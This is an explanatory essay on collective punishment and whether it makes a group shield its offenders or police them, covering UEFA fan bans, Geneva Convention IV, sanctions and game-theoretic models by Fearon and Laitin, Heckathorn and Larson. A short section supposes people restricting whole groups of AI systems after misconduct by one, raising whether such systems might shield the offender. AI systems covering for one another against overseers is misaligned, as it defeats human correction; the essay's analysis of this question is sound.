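# Collective punishment: does it unite a group or make its members restrain each other?

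## Collective punishment and the two responses it can provoke

Collective punishment means imposing a cost on all or many members of a group because of an act by one or a few of them. This happens routinely in European football. On 9 December 2025, supporters of the Lisbon club Sporting lit fireworks at a match in Munich. Eight days later UEFA, European football's governing body, fined the club €30,000 and barred it from selling tickets to its travelling fans for its next European match. UEFA's *Decisions of 17 December 2025* (2025) lists no other offence by Sporting's supporters, and most of the fans who lost the chance to travel had presumably not lit any fireworks.

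UEFA had announced the ticket ban a year earlier, in December 2024, but suspended it, and brought it into force when fans lit fireworks again. The new ruling added a second one-match ban, suspended for two years. Paris Saint-Germain received the same kind of suspended ban and an €80,000 fine for fireworks at its match against Arsenal on 30 May 2026, according to UEFA's *CEDB* (2026), a list of rulings by its disciplinary body. A suspended ban doesn't affect innocent fans unless someone offends, and it gives them a reason to care whether the people around them have brought fireworks. Governments have imposed harsher bans. After fans of Roma and Fiorentina fought on a motorway in January 2026, Italy's interior ministry banned both sets of supporters from travelling for the rest of the season, according to Schild's *When everyone pays for the wrongdoings of a few*.

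Suppose Sporting's fans know who lit the fireworks. They might take his flares off him at the turnstile next time, give his name to the club, or throw him out of the supporters' group. This is in-group policing, in which members of a group identify, restrain, report or punish their own offenders. The political scientists Fearon and Laitin (1996), in *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation*, used the term for the way ethnic groups keep the peace with their neighbours by disciplining their own people. The fans might instead hide the culprit, refuse to talk to investigators, and light twice as many flares at the next match to spite UEFA. This is the solidarity response, in which members of a punished group draw together, shield the offender or turn against the punisher.

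A group can unite against the punisher and restrain its own members at the same time, or do neither. Fans who despise UEFA may still confiscate flares because they want their tickets back, while many others will watch the match at home and give the punishment no more thought. Not all pressure between members is in-group policing. A supporters' group that threatens informers is also disciplining its own members, but it does so to protect the offender.

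### Four practices that often go under one name

The football ban is collective punishment in the strict sense because an outsider punishes a group for a member's act, and the punishment falls on people who did not commit it. Schild's narrower definition covers only cases in which the punisher cannot identify the offenders or cannot punish them individually. It includes punishing a crowd because an unidentified person in it lit a flare, but excludes an army's demolition of a known attacker's family home, which is among the most disputed cases in law.

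Indiscriminate violence hits people because of where they live or what group they belong to, while selective violence targets them for what they did as individuals. An army that shells a village to punish the villagers for an ambush is punishing them collectively, but not if it hits the village because its gunners fire at random, even if the same people die. The Special Court for Sierra Leone made this distinction in its case against two militia leaders. According to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Moinina Fofana and Allieu Kondewa*, the judges held that a court could convict for collective punishment on top of murder, cruel treatment and pillage, because the charge also required proof of a specific intent to punish collectively.

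Intentions can also overlap. *Concomitant Prohibitions* (Serralvo, 2022) describes another case before that court, over the killing of 63 civilians in Kailahun Town. The judges found that the killers meant both to terrorise the population and to punish supposed collaborators, so the massacre counted as two crimes. A researcher with a list of shelling dates rarely knows what the gunners intended, so most data on indiscriminate violence are evidence about collective punishment and not clear instances of it. The difference also affects the villagers' incentives, because they have a reason to stop ambushes if they expect shells only after an ambush, but not if they expect shells regardless.

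Comprehensive sanctions are economic penalties on a whole country, while targeted sanctions apply to named people, firms or sectors. TRANSCEND's *Sanctions as Collective Punishment* (2018), a short opinion piece, treats comprehensive sanctions as collective punishment without qualification, because they fall most heavily on the poorest and least guilty citizens. That seems right when the states imposing them want ordinary people to suffer for what their leaders did. It is less clear when the aim is to deprive an army of parts or money and the hardship is a side effect. Sanctions are also an awkward test of in-group policing because a government, unlike a fan who lights a flare in a crowd of thousands, commands the police and the courts, so citizens who would gladly restrain it may be unable to.

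Joint liability is an arrangement under which every member answers for any member's debt or offence. When an authority imposes it, for instance by making a village pay for any theft within its borders, it is collective punishment with the rules announced in advance. When members agree to it, as borrowers do when they guarantee each other's loans, it is not collective punishment, because a lender who collects from the guarantors is holding them to a promise. Agreed joint liability is still useful evidence of whether people who are liable for each other start to watch each other. But it probably makes in-group policing look more effective than it would be under collective punishment, because borrowers can choose partners they trust and can monitor, which members of a football crowd or a village under shellfire cannot do.

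### Other reasons why offences may fall

If fireworks became rarer after a ticket ban, in-group policing would be one explanation. There are at least three others:

- The penalty may deter the offender directly. He wants to travel to away matches too, or he does not want to cost his friends their trip, and he leaves the flares at home without anyone having told him to.
- The group may lose the capacity to act. Eintracht Frankfurt, whose fans threw objects as well as lighting fireworks in Barcelona, could sell no away tickets for two matches, the first of them against Qarabag on 21 January 2026, as Corcoran reported in *Bayern and Frankfurt cop hefty UEFA fines and temporary supporter bans*. An empty away section produces no flares, whatever the fans think of UEFA or of one another.
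- Members may leave. Some fans give up travelling, and villagers flee a district under shelling. Offences then fall in the place where the researcher is counting them, and may rise wherever the people went.

Direct deterrence can have a large effect by itself. Schild reports experiments in which collective punishment cut cheating by roughly 40%, even though the participants were anonymous and could not have policed each other.

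The count of offences can also mislead. Villagers who resent a collective fine may stop reporting thieves to the police who imposed it, so the official number of thefts drops while the thefts go on. The solidarity response then makes the fine look successful. Offences may also fall after a punishment because authorities tend to punish after an unusually bad spell, which is likely to be followed by a calmer one with or without a penalty.

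Other changes in the same period can also affect how a group behaves after a collective punishment. A ticket ban kept fans of Benfica, Sporting's Lisbon rival, out of a match in Turin because some of them had lit flares in Amsterdam, according to The Portugal Post. The same article mentions a Portuguese law with penalties of up to five years for using flares indoors, and a task force of several clubs that aims to rid stadiums of fireworks. If Benfica's fans lit fewer flares afterwards, it would be hard to tell how much of the change came from the ticket ban.

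A researcher who wants to demonstrate in-group policing therefore needs direct evidence of it, such as fans handing over names, confiscating flares or expelling someone from the supporters' club. Without that evidence, the researcher can compare two groups that face the same penalty, one whose members know each other and can see and reach each other, and one whose members are strangers. If offences fall only in the first group, policing becomes the likelier explanation. When offences don't fall, the result is just as hard to interpret. Some of Sporting's fans lit fireworks even though all of them faced a suspended ban, so the threat did not stop everyone, but this doesn't show how many flares other fans kept out of the stadium.

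Anger is a poor measure of solidarity for much the same reason. A survey in which most fans call UEFA's ticket ban unfair records their opinion of UEFA, which they can hold without risking or giving up anything. Fans show solidarity through riskier or more demanding acts, such as lying to an investigator, helping to pay the culprit's fine, or joining a protest that could get them banned. People can resent a punisher and still obey him. They can also resent the offender who brought the penalty on them, and even fans who march against the ban may want the person who lit the flare gone. A questionnaire that asks only about the punisher will miss this resentment.

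### The legal ban and the moral objection

Collective punishment is illegal in war and under occupation. Article 33 of the *Geneva Convention Relative to the Protection of Civilian Persons* (1949), or Geneva Convention IV, forbids punishing a protected person "for an offence he or she has not personally committed", as well as collective penalties, reprisals and all measures of intimidation. Protected persons are, roughly, civilians in the hands of a foreign power during an armed conflict or occupation. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Collective punishment* lists parallel rules for prisoners of war and in the two Additional Protocols of 1977, and traces the ban to the principle that only individuals can bear criminal responsibility. *Collective punishments*, an entry in the online casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross, classes a breach as a war crime.

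Geneva Convention IV does not cover football bans or most sanctions. TRANSCEND's piece concludes that sanctions on whole countries are a war crime under the convention, but most citizens of a sanctioned country are in the hands of their own government, and often there is no war.

No treaty defines collective punishment, as Serralvo points out. The Hague Regulations of 1907 barred general penalties on a population for acts for which it could not "be regarded as jointly and severally responsible", which left an occupier some room to argue that the population *was* responsible. Article 33 has no such qualification, but it leaves open what counts as a penalty. The ICRC published an updated commentary on the Convention in 2025, after five years of research and consultation, according to Henckaerts's *Protecting civilians in good faith* (2025). That commentary makes the purpose of a measure the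 "decisive criterion", according to Just Security's *Closing Loopholes Across Time* (2026). A curfew may be lawful if it is meant to keep people off the streets during a search, but the same curfew is unlawful if the commander is using it to punish the town for an attack. Even withdrawing travel permits or stopping family visits to prisoners can count as collective punishment, because the harm need not be serious and the measure need not be illegal in itself. Since commanders seldom announce a punitive purpose, the commentary suggests looking at what officials said at the time and whether the measure continued after the security reason for it had ended.

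A deterrent aim does not make collective punishment lawful. For decades Israel has argued that it demolishes the homes of militants or their families to deter, not to punish, and its Supreme Court has generally agreed. Serralvo replies that the ban on collective punishment is absolute and that any sanction is partly meant to deter, so a deterrent aim cannot exempt a measure from the ban. An occupier who punishes a village so that the villagers will restrain their own fighters therefore breaks the law, even if the villagers do restrain them.

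The moral objection to collective punishment is that innocent people suffer. Schild calls this the retributivist view, on which only the blameworthy deserve punishment, and contrasts it with the consequentialist view, on which collective punishment could be justified if it reduced harm enough, especially where nobody can identify the offender. Lawford-Smith (2018), in *What's wrong with collective punishment?*, partly defends collective punishment on different grounds. She argues that some groups are organised well enough to count as agents, and can be blameworthy for what they do as groups. Punishing such a group means punishing its members, which she finds acceptable so long as the penalty affects them in their role as members. This might cover a company that pollutes a river. It hardly applies to the flare case, because the travelling supporters did not decide as a group to light anything.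 The consequentialist argument therefore matters most for individuals who offend in loosely organised groups. It depends on how the group responds, because a penalty that turns the group against the punisher harms innocent people and may also lead to more offences.

### The question for AI systems

People could face the same problem if they restricted a whole group of AI systems because of misconduct by one or a few of them. The group might be every copy of one model, every model from one company, or all AI systems in use, and members could observe or influence each other much more in some of these groups than in others. A company that halts all its models to look for a shared fault may not intend to punish them, but the halt would still restrict systems that had done nothing wrong. Most of the evidence on how members of a punished group behave comes from humans, and it applies to AI systems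 only to the extent that they can learn of the penalty, connect it with the offender's conduct and act on what they know.

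## The Fearon-Laitin model of reprisal and in-group policing

Neighbouring ethnic groups live in peace far more often than they fight, although journalists and academics tend to give the opposite impression. Members of different groups cheat, insult and rob each other, often where no court or police force would step in, yet most of these quarrels stay between the people who started them. Using game theory, Fearon and Laitin found two possible explanations for this. People may treat outsiders well because they fear that one offence would turn the two groups against each other, or because their own group would punish the offender.

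In the model, reprisal and in-group policing are alternatives. A group does not retaliate against its neighbours if it trusts them to discipline their own offenders. This makes it harder to defend collective punishment as a way to bring about in-group policing.

### The game

Take two groups of equal size whose members meet in pairs to trade. In each period everyone gets one partner at random. With probability p the partner comes from the other group, and with probability 1 − p from the person's own. The two then play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each chooses to cooperate (trade honestly) or defect (cheat) without knowing what the other will do. A person's payoff depends on both choices:

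| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Person cooperates | 1 | −β |
| Person defects | α | 0 |

Because α is larger than 1, a person gains more by cheating an honest partner than by dealing honestly with him. The victim loses β. In a single meeting, each person does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both get 0 when they could have had 1 each. But the meetings go on with no fixed end, and the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much people value later payoffs. If δ is 0.95, a payoff in the next period is worth 95% of the same payoff now.

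The model's crucial assumption is that members of a group recognise each other and know how each of them has behaved, but cannot tell outsiders apart. A trader cheated by someone from the other group knows which group he came from, but neither she nor her friends could identify him the next day. Bhavnani and Backer (1999), in *Localized Ethnic Conflict and Genocide*, object that this is too stark for countries such as Rwanda and Burundi, where the groups live intermixed. They concede that Fearon and Laitin meant it as a simplification of a milder claim, that people can learn about their own group more easily than about others.

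An equilibrium is a set of rules that nobody can gain by breaking as long as everyone else follows them. The reasoning applies to any players who meet repeatedly, have something to lose in later meetings and know how members of their own group have behaved. AI systems would have to meet the same conditions, and models that keep no record of one another's conduct would fail the last one.

### Peace through fear of a spiral

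In the spiral equilibrium, people cooperate with outsiders until somebody on either side cheats in a cross-group meeting. From then on, everyone cheats every outsider. Members of each group still cooperate with each other and punish individuals who cheat a fellow member.

Consider someone who is tempted to cheat an outsider. He gains α − 1 today, the difference between cheating an honest partner and trading with him. His own group does nothing to him, so he loses only his future trade with outsiders. That trade was worth 1 in each cross-group meeting, and such meetings make up a share p of the total, so he loses p in every later period. Discounted to the present, the loss is

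pδ + pδ² + pδ³ + … = pδ/(1 − δ).

He behaves honestly if the loss is at least as large as the gain. Rearranging gives the condition for the spiral equilibrium:

p ≥ (α − 1)(1 − δ)/δ.

With α = 1.1 and δ = 0.95, the right-hand side is 0.1 × 0.05/0.95, or about 0.0053. Fear of a spiral can therefore keep the peace even if only about one meeting in 190 is with an outsider. If cheating is more tempting, people need more contact with outsiders to have enough to lose. Increasing α to 2 raises the minimum to about one meeting in 19.

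In a spiral equilibrium, a would-be cheat holds back because he would lose his own trade. His fellow members' losses do not affect his decision, so the threat deters him directly even though the punishment is collective. The strategies in this equilibrium do not include any effort by other members to stop him.

### Peace through policing

In the in-group policing equilibrium, people cooperate with every outsider no matter what other outsiders have done, and each group punishes its own cheats. Larson's *A Failure to Communicate* restates the rules to also cover groups where gossip spreads poorly. A member is punished for T periods if he cheats an outsider, cheats a fellow member in good standing, or cooperates with a fellow member who is being punished. During those periods, his fellow members cheat him whenever they meet him, and he must keep cooperating.

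The punishment costs him 1 + β in each meeting with his own group, because he loses β where he would otherwise have earned 1. A share 1 − p of his meetings are of this kind. If the punishment lasts a single period, an honest trader has no reason to cheat an outsider so long as

α − 1 ≤ δ(1 − p)(1 + β).

Suppose β is also 1.1 and one meeting in ten is with an outsider. A member who cheats an outsider then gains 0.1 and loses about 1.8. The loss grows as contact between the groups becomes rarer, because he spends more of his time among the people punishing him. The policing equilibrium therefore has no lower limit on p. When two groups hardly ever meet, their members have too little to lose from a spiral for fear of it to restrain them, but a group can still punish a member for cheating a stranger he will never see again.

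The model's rules make punishment easy, perhaps too easy. Someone who meets an offender is allowed to cheat him and receives α, which is more than he would get by trading. Outside the model, punishing someone often means denouncing a cousin or confronting a violent man, and people may prefer to do nothing.

### Why too much contact undermines both

Both equilibria also have an upper limit on p, because both depend on in-group punishment to keep members from cheating each other. The hard part is to make the offender accept his punishment. If he cheats back when a fellow member comes to cheat him, he saves β today, and the group starts his punishment again from the beginning. This adds one period to the end of his sentence. He submits only if

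β ≤ δ^T(1 − p)(1 + β),

where δ^T is δ multiplied by itself T times. A longer sentence makes this harder to satisfy, since the extra period lies further in the future and worries him less. With a one-period punishment, δ = 0.95 and β = 1.1, the condition holds only if p is below about 0.45. Someone who does more than 45% of his trade with outsiders can afford to ignore what his own group does to him.

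For these values, a policing equilibrium exists when cross-group meetings make up less than about 45% of all meetings, and a spiral equilibrium exists when they make up between about 0.5% and 45%. Either equilibrium could therefore keep the peace over most of the range below 45%, and the model does not predict which one two groups will reach. Bhavnani and Backer count this among the model's omissions.

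### What happens when someone makes a mistake

If everyone follows the rules, nobody cheats or punishes, so the two equilibria look identical. Their outcomes differ when people make mistakes. Suppose 1,000 cross-group pairs meet in each period, and each of the 2,000 people has a 0.001 chance of cheating by accident or doing something that looks like cheating. The chance that nobody does either is 0.999^2000, or about 13.5%. In a spiral equilibrium, one such incident ends cooperation between the groups, so cooperation has about an 86% chance of breaking down in each period and less than a 2% chance of surviving two.

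Mistakes also weaken the threat. A person who expects the peace to collapse anyway has less reason to protect it, and his own cheating matters only if nobody else slips in the same period. To account for this, one can replace δ in the spiral condition with δ times the chance that nobody slips. The table shows the results for α = 1.1, δ = 0.95 and an error rate of 0.001.

| Cross-group pairs per period | Chance of at least one mistake | Lowest p at which fear of a spiral deters cheating |
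|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 18% | 2.9% |
| 500 | 63% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | none |

At 1,000 pairs, the minimum of 68% exceeds the upper limit of about 45%, so no amount of contact would support a permanent spiral threat. At 2,000 pairs, the threat would not deter anyone even if people met only outsiders. Fear of a spiral could therefore plausibly keep the peace between two hamlets, but probably not between two large populations.

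The groups could agree to forgive each other after a while. If cooperation resumes after ten periods of conflict, and mistakes are too rare to matter, the minimum p rises from 0.5% to about 1.3%. If it resumes after only one, the minimum is about 10.5%. A shorter spiral does less damage but is also a weaker deterrent, so groups with little contact need a longer one.

Under policing, the same error rate produces an average of two offenders per period among the 2,000 people. Their own groups punish those two, and everyone else goes on trading. Wilson (2015), in *Social identity, cross-cutting cleavages, and explaining the breakdown of interethnic cooperation*, therefore treats policing as the more stable arrangement. Bhavnani and Backer think its advantage in the model is marginal. The arithmetic supports Wilson once many pairs meet, but it assumes that each group sees every offence and never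 punishes the wrong person.

### The offended side has to hold back

Under the policing rules, a trader who has been cheated by an outsider cooperates with the next outsider she meets. If she cheated him in revenge, her own group would have to punish her. Policing therefore restrains would-be avengers as well as cheats, and nobody carries out collective punishment in this equilibrium. Each group leaves the other's offenders alone because it expects their own group to punish them. Reprisals would upset this arrangement, because a group whose members will be cheated whether or not it disciplines its offenders no longer gains peace by disciplining them.

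In-group policing could fail if the offender's group colludes, letting him cheat outsiders, sharing the proceeds and sparing him the punishment. Although no member gains by breaking the policing rules alone, the members might all gain by dropping them together. Fearon and Laitin argue that to prevent this, the offended group must either be able to see that the offender was punished or keep a threat of reprisal in reserve.

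Victims cannot easily verify that the offender's group has punished the right person, because outsiders in the model cannot tell the members of a group apart. If the group flogs a man in the marketplace, he could be a scapegoat rather than the man who cheated them. The victims would need a witness who can recognise the culprit, or leaders in the offender's group whose word they trust.

A policing equilibrium can also include collective punishment, as a threat held in reserve. The victims wait to see what the offender's group does and retaliate against the whole group only if it does nothing, so its members can avoid retaliation by acting against him. In a spiral equilibrium, by contrast, the offence itself triggers retaliation against the whole group.

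Nakao and Chai (2011) go further in *Criminal conflict as collective punishment*, arguing that groups attack the offender's whole community to make it police itself, since neighbours and relatives can watch and punish him more easily than strangers can. They compare this with two other explanations of why a single crime leads to a communal war: avengers may attack the group because they cannot find the culprit, or because he will suffer more if they kill someone he loves.

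The first of these rests on the same assumption as the Fearon-Laitin model, and Nakao and Chai raise two objections to it. If avengers targeted groups only because they couldn't identify the culprit, victims who saw a tall man with blue eyes might take revenge on tall men with blue eyes, but such conflicts are almost unheard of. Groups have also gone to war when everyone knew who the culprit was. Both points suggest that avengers have some other reason for targeting groups. They might do so because ethnic groups can discipline their members, which tall men cannot. They might equally do so because they already disliked the group or believe that relatives share guilt.

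The historical evidence for their preferred explanation is suggestive at best. Anthropologists reported that Inupiat around Point Barrow in Alaska feared feuds so much that they withdrew support from troublemakers and sometimes drove them out. Among the Nyakyusa of Tanzania, a wronged husband who could not find the adulterer might kill anyone from the man's village, and villages banished thieves and adulterers because they brought misfortune on their neighbours. This looks like policing under the threat of reprisal. But according to the same report, such killings commonly led to war between the two villages, so the threat did not reliably keep the peace. Nakao and Chai acknowledge that they cannot show the mechanism always applies. They collected cases in which fear of a feud accompanied in-group discipline, and did not count those in which a reprisal led the targeted group to unite.

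### Small groups, large groups and overlapping ones

According to Fearon and Laitin, when the groups differ in size, the smaller one is more likely to police itself. This can happen because its members meet outsiders more often. Suppose a minority of 1,000 people lives beside a majority of 100,000, and 100 cross-group pairs meet in each period. A member of the minority then has a 10% chance of meeting an outsider, and a member of the majority has a 0.1% chance. With the earlier values of α and δ, fear of a spiral deters people only if at least 0.5% of their meetings are with outsiders. That fear would restrain the minority's members but not the majority's, who would lose little if trade with the minority ended.

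The minority would lose a tenth of its trade in a breakdown, so its members have a strong common interest in stopping anyone who might cause one. The majority has much less reason to care what its own members do to the minority. The model therefore predicts that policing will come mainly from the side more exposed to reprisals, which need not be the side that offends more.

Very small minorities may still find in-group policing difficult. If the minority in this example had 200 members, half of their meetings would be with outsiders, which is above the upper limit of about 45%. An offender could then make his living among the majority even if his own people shunned him.

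Wilson extends the framework from two equal groups to any number of groups of any size, and allows people to belong to several at once. A Catholic docker who cheats a Protestant docker has cheated an outsider if religion is the relevant identity, and a workmate if occupation is. The context determines which identity is relevant, and the players are uncertain beforehand which it will be. The model's predictions depend on who counts as an insider. If the two men see each other as dockers, the other dockers know the culprit and can punish him themselves. If they see each other as Catholic and Protestant, the victim is again dealing with a stranger and the quarrel may spread. A punishment that falls on all Catholics could push people towards identifying by religion, although Wilson built the framework to explain how cooperation breaks down, not to measure the effect of penalties.

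### Discipline in the service of violence

A group that can punish its members for attacking outsiders can also punish them for refusing to attack. Fearon and Laitin acknowledge this possibility but do not model it. Bhavnani and Backer started from it to explain why some reprisals in Rwanda and Burundi stayed local while others became genocides. After a Hutu uprising in 1988, the Tutsi-dominated Burundian army killed about 20,000 Hutu in two localities. After an only slightly better organised uprising in 1972, it had killed between 80,000 and 200,000 across the country. In Rwanda, the army killed between 10,000 and 13,000 Tutsi in the winter of 1963–64, while the genocide of 1994 killed between 500,000 and 800,000 people.

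Bhavnani and Backer built a computer simulation in which people vary in how readily they turn to violence, form their own beliefs about the other group, and react to messages that ethnic violence has broken out. Members of the dominant group also face metanorms, which are sanctions for failing to take part in the violence. Stronger metanorms led to more extensive violence. High trust between the groups tended to produce intense violence that died down quickly, while low trust tended to produce more moderate violence that lasted longer.

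A simulation of this kind can show that pressure on bystanders is enough to turn a limited massacre into a much larger one, but not that this happened in 1972 or 1994, because its authors chose the rules with those episodes in mind. Killers in Rwanda undoubtedly did attack their own side, however. Nakao and Chai point out that Hutu extremists murdered moderate Hutu as well as Tutsi.

The people under pressure in these cases belonged to the group that carried out the reprisals. But a punished group could also use its discipline to put pressure on members, as football supporters do when they threaten informers. A group's ability to police its members is therefore a poor predictor of how it will respond to collective punishment.

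### Who hears about the offence

In-group policing depends on members hearing about each other's offences. Larson dropped the assumption that everyone in a group knows everything and instead modelled a network in which members pass news only to their own contacts. Only members who have heard about an offence against an outsider can then punish the offender. If the news reaches a fraction z of the group before the punishment ends, the expected punishment is proportional to z.

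With the values used above (a one-period punishment and one meeting in ten with an outsider), news that reaches about 6% of the group is enough to deter an honest member from cheating outsiders. But news of an offender's defiance has to reach about 61% to make him submit to his punishment. A group in which news spreads patchily may therefore deter honest members from cheating but fail to make offenders accept punishment.

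The arrangement of contacts also matters. Larson compares two groups of six people, one with 11 links between members and the other with six. The group with 11 links is worse at punishing its most isolated member. He has a single contact, so after one round only one of the other five people, or 20%, knows what he did, however many links the others have with each other. In the group with six links, news of any offence reaches at least 40%.

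If some members are isolated enough, full cooperation becomes impossible. Larson describes equilibria in which most members behave well and a few on the margins go on cheating, mainly at the expense of outsiders. An outside punisher who saw repeated offences from the same group could easily conclude that it was protecting its offenders, when its members were policing all the offenders they heard about. Punishing the whole group more harshly would not help its members learn about the others.

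Even this version makes assumptions that favor policing. Larson's model has no links between the groups, so the victim cannot tell the offender's group what happened. The group learns of it from the offender, who reports it truthfully. A real offender would lie or say nothing, and his group would need another source. Friendships across the ethnic line might provide one, but *Interethnic conflict and the potential dangers of cross-group ties* (Larson 2016) shows with a later model that some of these ties make peace less likely.

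The American Journal of Political Science's *AJPS Author Summary* (2016) describes an experiment by Larson and Janet Lewis on how news travels in two rural Ugandan villages. The villages were alike in most ways, but one was ethnically homogeneous and the other mixed. In each village, the researchers planted the news that every adult who came to an event three days later and answered a survey would get a valuable block of soap. More than eight times as many people heard about it in the homogeneous village. That fits the assumption that news moves easily within an ethnic group. The usual explanation is that such groups have denser social networks, but here the mixed village had the denser network.

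Larson and Lewis suggest that people are slightly more reluctant to share news with someone from another group. In a village with many ties across ethnic lines, people have more of their conversations with those they trust a little less, so they miss more chances to share news, and those who don't hear it can't pass it on. Larson and Lewis reproduced the effect in simulations on the two villages' actual networks. With only one village of each kind, some other difference between them could explain the gap. News of free soap may also travel differently from news that a neighbour is a thief. People might have reasons to hide news of a thief from outsiders and repeat it eagerly among themselves, or to do the reverse.

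### Do people punish their own?

Fearon and Laitin supported their model with historical cases, including the self-governing religious communities of the Ottoman Empire, and concluded that both equilibria occur in practice. Because these cases were picked to illustrate the model, they cannot show how common either equilibrium is. Later researchers have tested some parts of the model more directly, with mixed results.

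*Nationalism and Social Sanctioning Across Ethnic Lines* (2017), one of these tests, reports games played with members of two ethnic groups on the border between Kenya and Tanzania. One player divided a sum of money with another, and a third could pay to reduce the income of a divider who had been unfair. In a second version, chance determined the division, which let the researchers separate the wish to punish from a dislike of inequality. Ethnicity made no difference to punishment in Tanzania. In Kenya, people punished more when an outsider had been unfair to a member of their own group, but they did not punish their own group more harshly. This looks more like the start of a reprisal than like policing.

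Bartos and Levely (2018), in *Sanctioning and Trustworthiness across Ethnic Groups*, tested whether punishment works better when it comes from one's own group. They used a trust game in Afghanistan, in which one player hands money to another and relies on him to return a fair share. The possibility of a sanction made people more trustworthy when the person holding it belonged to another ethnic group, but not when that person was a co-ethnic. This counts against Nakao and Chai's claim that discipline from inside a group is more effective than discipline from outside. One reason may be that people were already more trustworthy towards their own group without a sanction, which left less room for improvement.

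Neither experiment refutes the policing equilibrium. In the model, people punish their own offenders because they will keep meeting each other and because their group expects it, and a short game lacks most of these conditions. The Kenyan result does suggest that people have no general habit of punishing their own side first. If so, policing has to come from the incentives and institutions around them.

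Tajima (2013) examines those institutions in *The Institutional Basis of Intercommunal Order*, a study of the communal violence that broke out in Indonesia as authoritarian rule collapsed. Fearon and Laitin model places without a state, but Indonesian villages had both a state and their own informal arrangements. Tajima argues that order held where the two were aligned. In a later book, Tajima (2014) argues that communities where soldiers had often stepped in to stop quarrels came to depend on them, while communities that had seen less of the army developed their own ways of keeping the peace. When the army's control weakened, the dependent communities were more vulnerable to violence.

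Soldiers may have intervened most in villages that were already violent, which would make their presence look harmful even if it was not. To address this, Tajima used each village's distance to the nearest security posts as a stand-in for past intervention. This helps only if distance affected later violence solely through intervention, and remote villages differ from others in many ways, including how much their inhabitants deal with outsiders. The study also does not record whether villagers kept order by punishing their own offenders or because they feared a wider fight, so it does not show which of the two equilibria was at work. Its results do suggest that when an outside force takes over keeping the peace, a community can become less able to do so alone.

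## Models of when punished groups restrain members and when they resist

A group that can discipline its members can use that power to help the punisher or to resist. The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn modelled this choice in papers published in 1988 and 1990. As Oliver (1993) explains in *Formal Models of Collective Action*, a review of the field, Heckathorn starts with people who would all rather break a rule than keep it, and who don't harm each other by breaking it. An outside authority then announces that it will punish everyone if it catches anyone breaking the rule, which gives each member a stake in what the others do.

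Members may respond by enforcing a compliance norm on each other, a rule to obey the outside authority. Or they may enforce an oppositional norm, a rule to resist the authority or shield offenders from it. A grant summary on Grantome, a database of research awards, gives examples of peer pressure that undermines official rules, such as students who support each other's drinking and workers who hold down output. In Heckathorn's 1990 model, everyone starts by breaking the rule. Members then decide in sequence whether to use their influence to enforce obedience or revolt, until nobody wants to change their decision.

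### What tips a group towards obedience or revolt

Suppose ten conscripts share a barracks where the commander forbids drinking. Drinking is worth 4 to each conscript, but each one who drinks brings an expected penalty of 1 on himself and on each of the other nine. A conscript who thinks only of himself will drink, because by abstaining he would lose 4 and avoid a penalty of only 1. But if all ten abstain, each loses 4 and avoids a penalty of 10. Each is then 6 better off than if all had drunk, so they all have a reason to support a compliance norm.

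Suppose the commander catches fewer drinkers, so that the penalty each man expects falls to 0.3 per drinker. If all ten abstain, each gives up 4 to avoid a penalty of 3. A conscript still gains whenever somebody else abstains, but he would rather have no norm than one that binds him too, so he has a reason to resist any comrade who tries to enforce it. A more demanding rule has the same effect. If each man gave up 12 by abstaining, avoiding even the original penalty of 10 would not be worthwhile.

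In *The Dynamics and Dilemmas of Collective Action*, Heckathorn (1996) states the general rule that when contributing costs more than the shared benefit is worth, a group does better if nobody contributes. He gives the example of his own relatives, who decided they were spending too much on holiday gifts and drew names so that each adult would buy only one.

The burden of keeping watch on each other must also be small enough. If it exceeded 6 for each conscript, they would do better to drink and take the penalties. The group would then neither obey nor organise a revolt, which Heckathorn's model also allows. The commander could change this by punishing individual drinkers on top of the collective penalty. If a drinker expected an extra penalty of more than 3 for himself, he would do better to abstain even without pressure from his comrades.

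Members who police others need not obey the rule themselves. A conscript who stops a comrade from drinking gains 1 and gives up nothing, so he may well police others and go on drinking. Heckathorn calls this hypocritical compliance. In his model, cooperation often begins this way, and many groups settle into a lasting division of labour in which some members obey while others take on the work of making them obey. An authority that caught an enforcer breaking the rule could wrongly conclude that the group was not policing itself.

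### Cohesion can strengthen either norm

In Heckathorn's 1988 analysis, compliance is more stable when members have more control over each other. That helps the authority only if members use their control to enforce obedience. In *Collective Action, Rival Incentives, and the Emergence of Antisocial Norms*, Kitts (2006) used computer simulations to look for conditions in which members would instead enforce the opposite. The simulations varied how much people earned by contributing to a shared goal, how much they had to compete for these rewards, and how strongly they influenced each other. Peer pressure encouraged contributions under a broad range of conditions, but under others the rewards led members to discourage each other from contributing. A mathematical follow-up, *Dynamics and Stability of Collective Action Norms* (2008), confirmed that cohesion, which usually increases cooperation,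 could then reduce it.

Competition for rewards is important to this result. If a firm pays a bonus only to its most productive worker, each worker gains when the others slow down. Most collective penalties create no such rivalry. Under a ticket ban, for example, banning one fan doesn't spare another. Kitts's finding applies more directly when an authority exempts a few well-behaved members, because members competing for an exemption may want the others to misbehave.

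An oppositional norm may also have less support than it appears to. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, argue that people sometimes enforce norms they privately reject, to show that they conform out of conviction and not because of social pressure. They demonstrated this in laboratory experiments with a wine tasting and an academic text. Disagreeing about wine is very different from informing on a neighbour, but the same motive could operate in a punished village, and some of the people who shun informers there may secretly hope that somebody will inform.

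### One member's decision to police

Policing benefits every member of the group, including those who don't help with it, so each member would prefer that somebody else did it. Oliver makes this point against the economist Mancur Olson, who had argued that groups overcome free-riding by rewarding people who contribute or punishing people who don't. Members can also free-ride on the work of providing those rewards and punishments.

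As an illustration, a member will police an offender if

fall in the member's own expected penalty > cost of policing + expected reprisal from peers.

The last term can be large. In an earlier paper, *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action* (1980), Oliver found that punishment works well when a group needs everyone to cooperate, as when one member's offence brings a penalty on all. But she also found that people tend to punish unevenly and in cycles, and that punishment can create hostilities that disrupt the cooperation it enforces.

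Suppose an authority fines a group 1,000 for an offence and the members split the fine equally. One member can confront a would-be offender, which lowers the chance of the fine by 50 percentage points. The confrontation takes time and trouble that the member values at 5. He also faces a 10% chance of a reprisal, which would do him harm he values at 100, so his expected loss from reprisal is 10.

| | Group of 5 | Group of 500 |
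|---|---|---|
| Each member's share of the fine | 200 | 2 |
| Fall in the member's own expected penalty | 100 | 1 |
| Cost of policing plus expected reprisal | 15 | 15 |
| Fall in the whole group's expected penalty | 500 | 500 |
| Does he police? | Yes | No |

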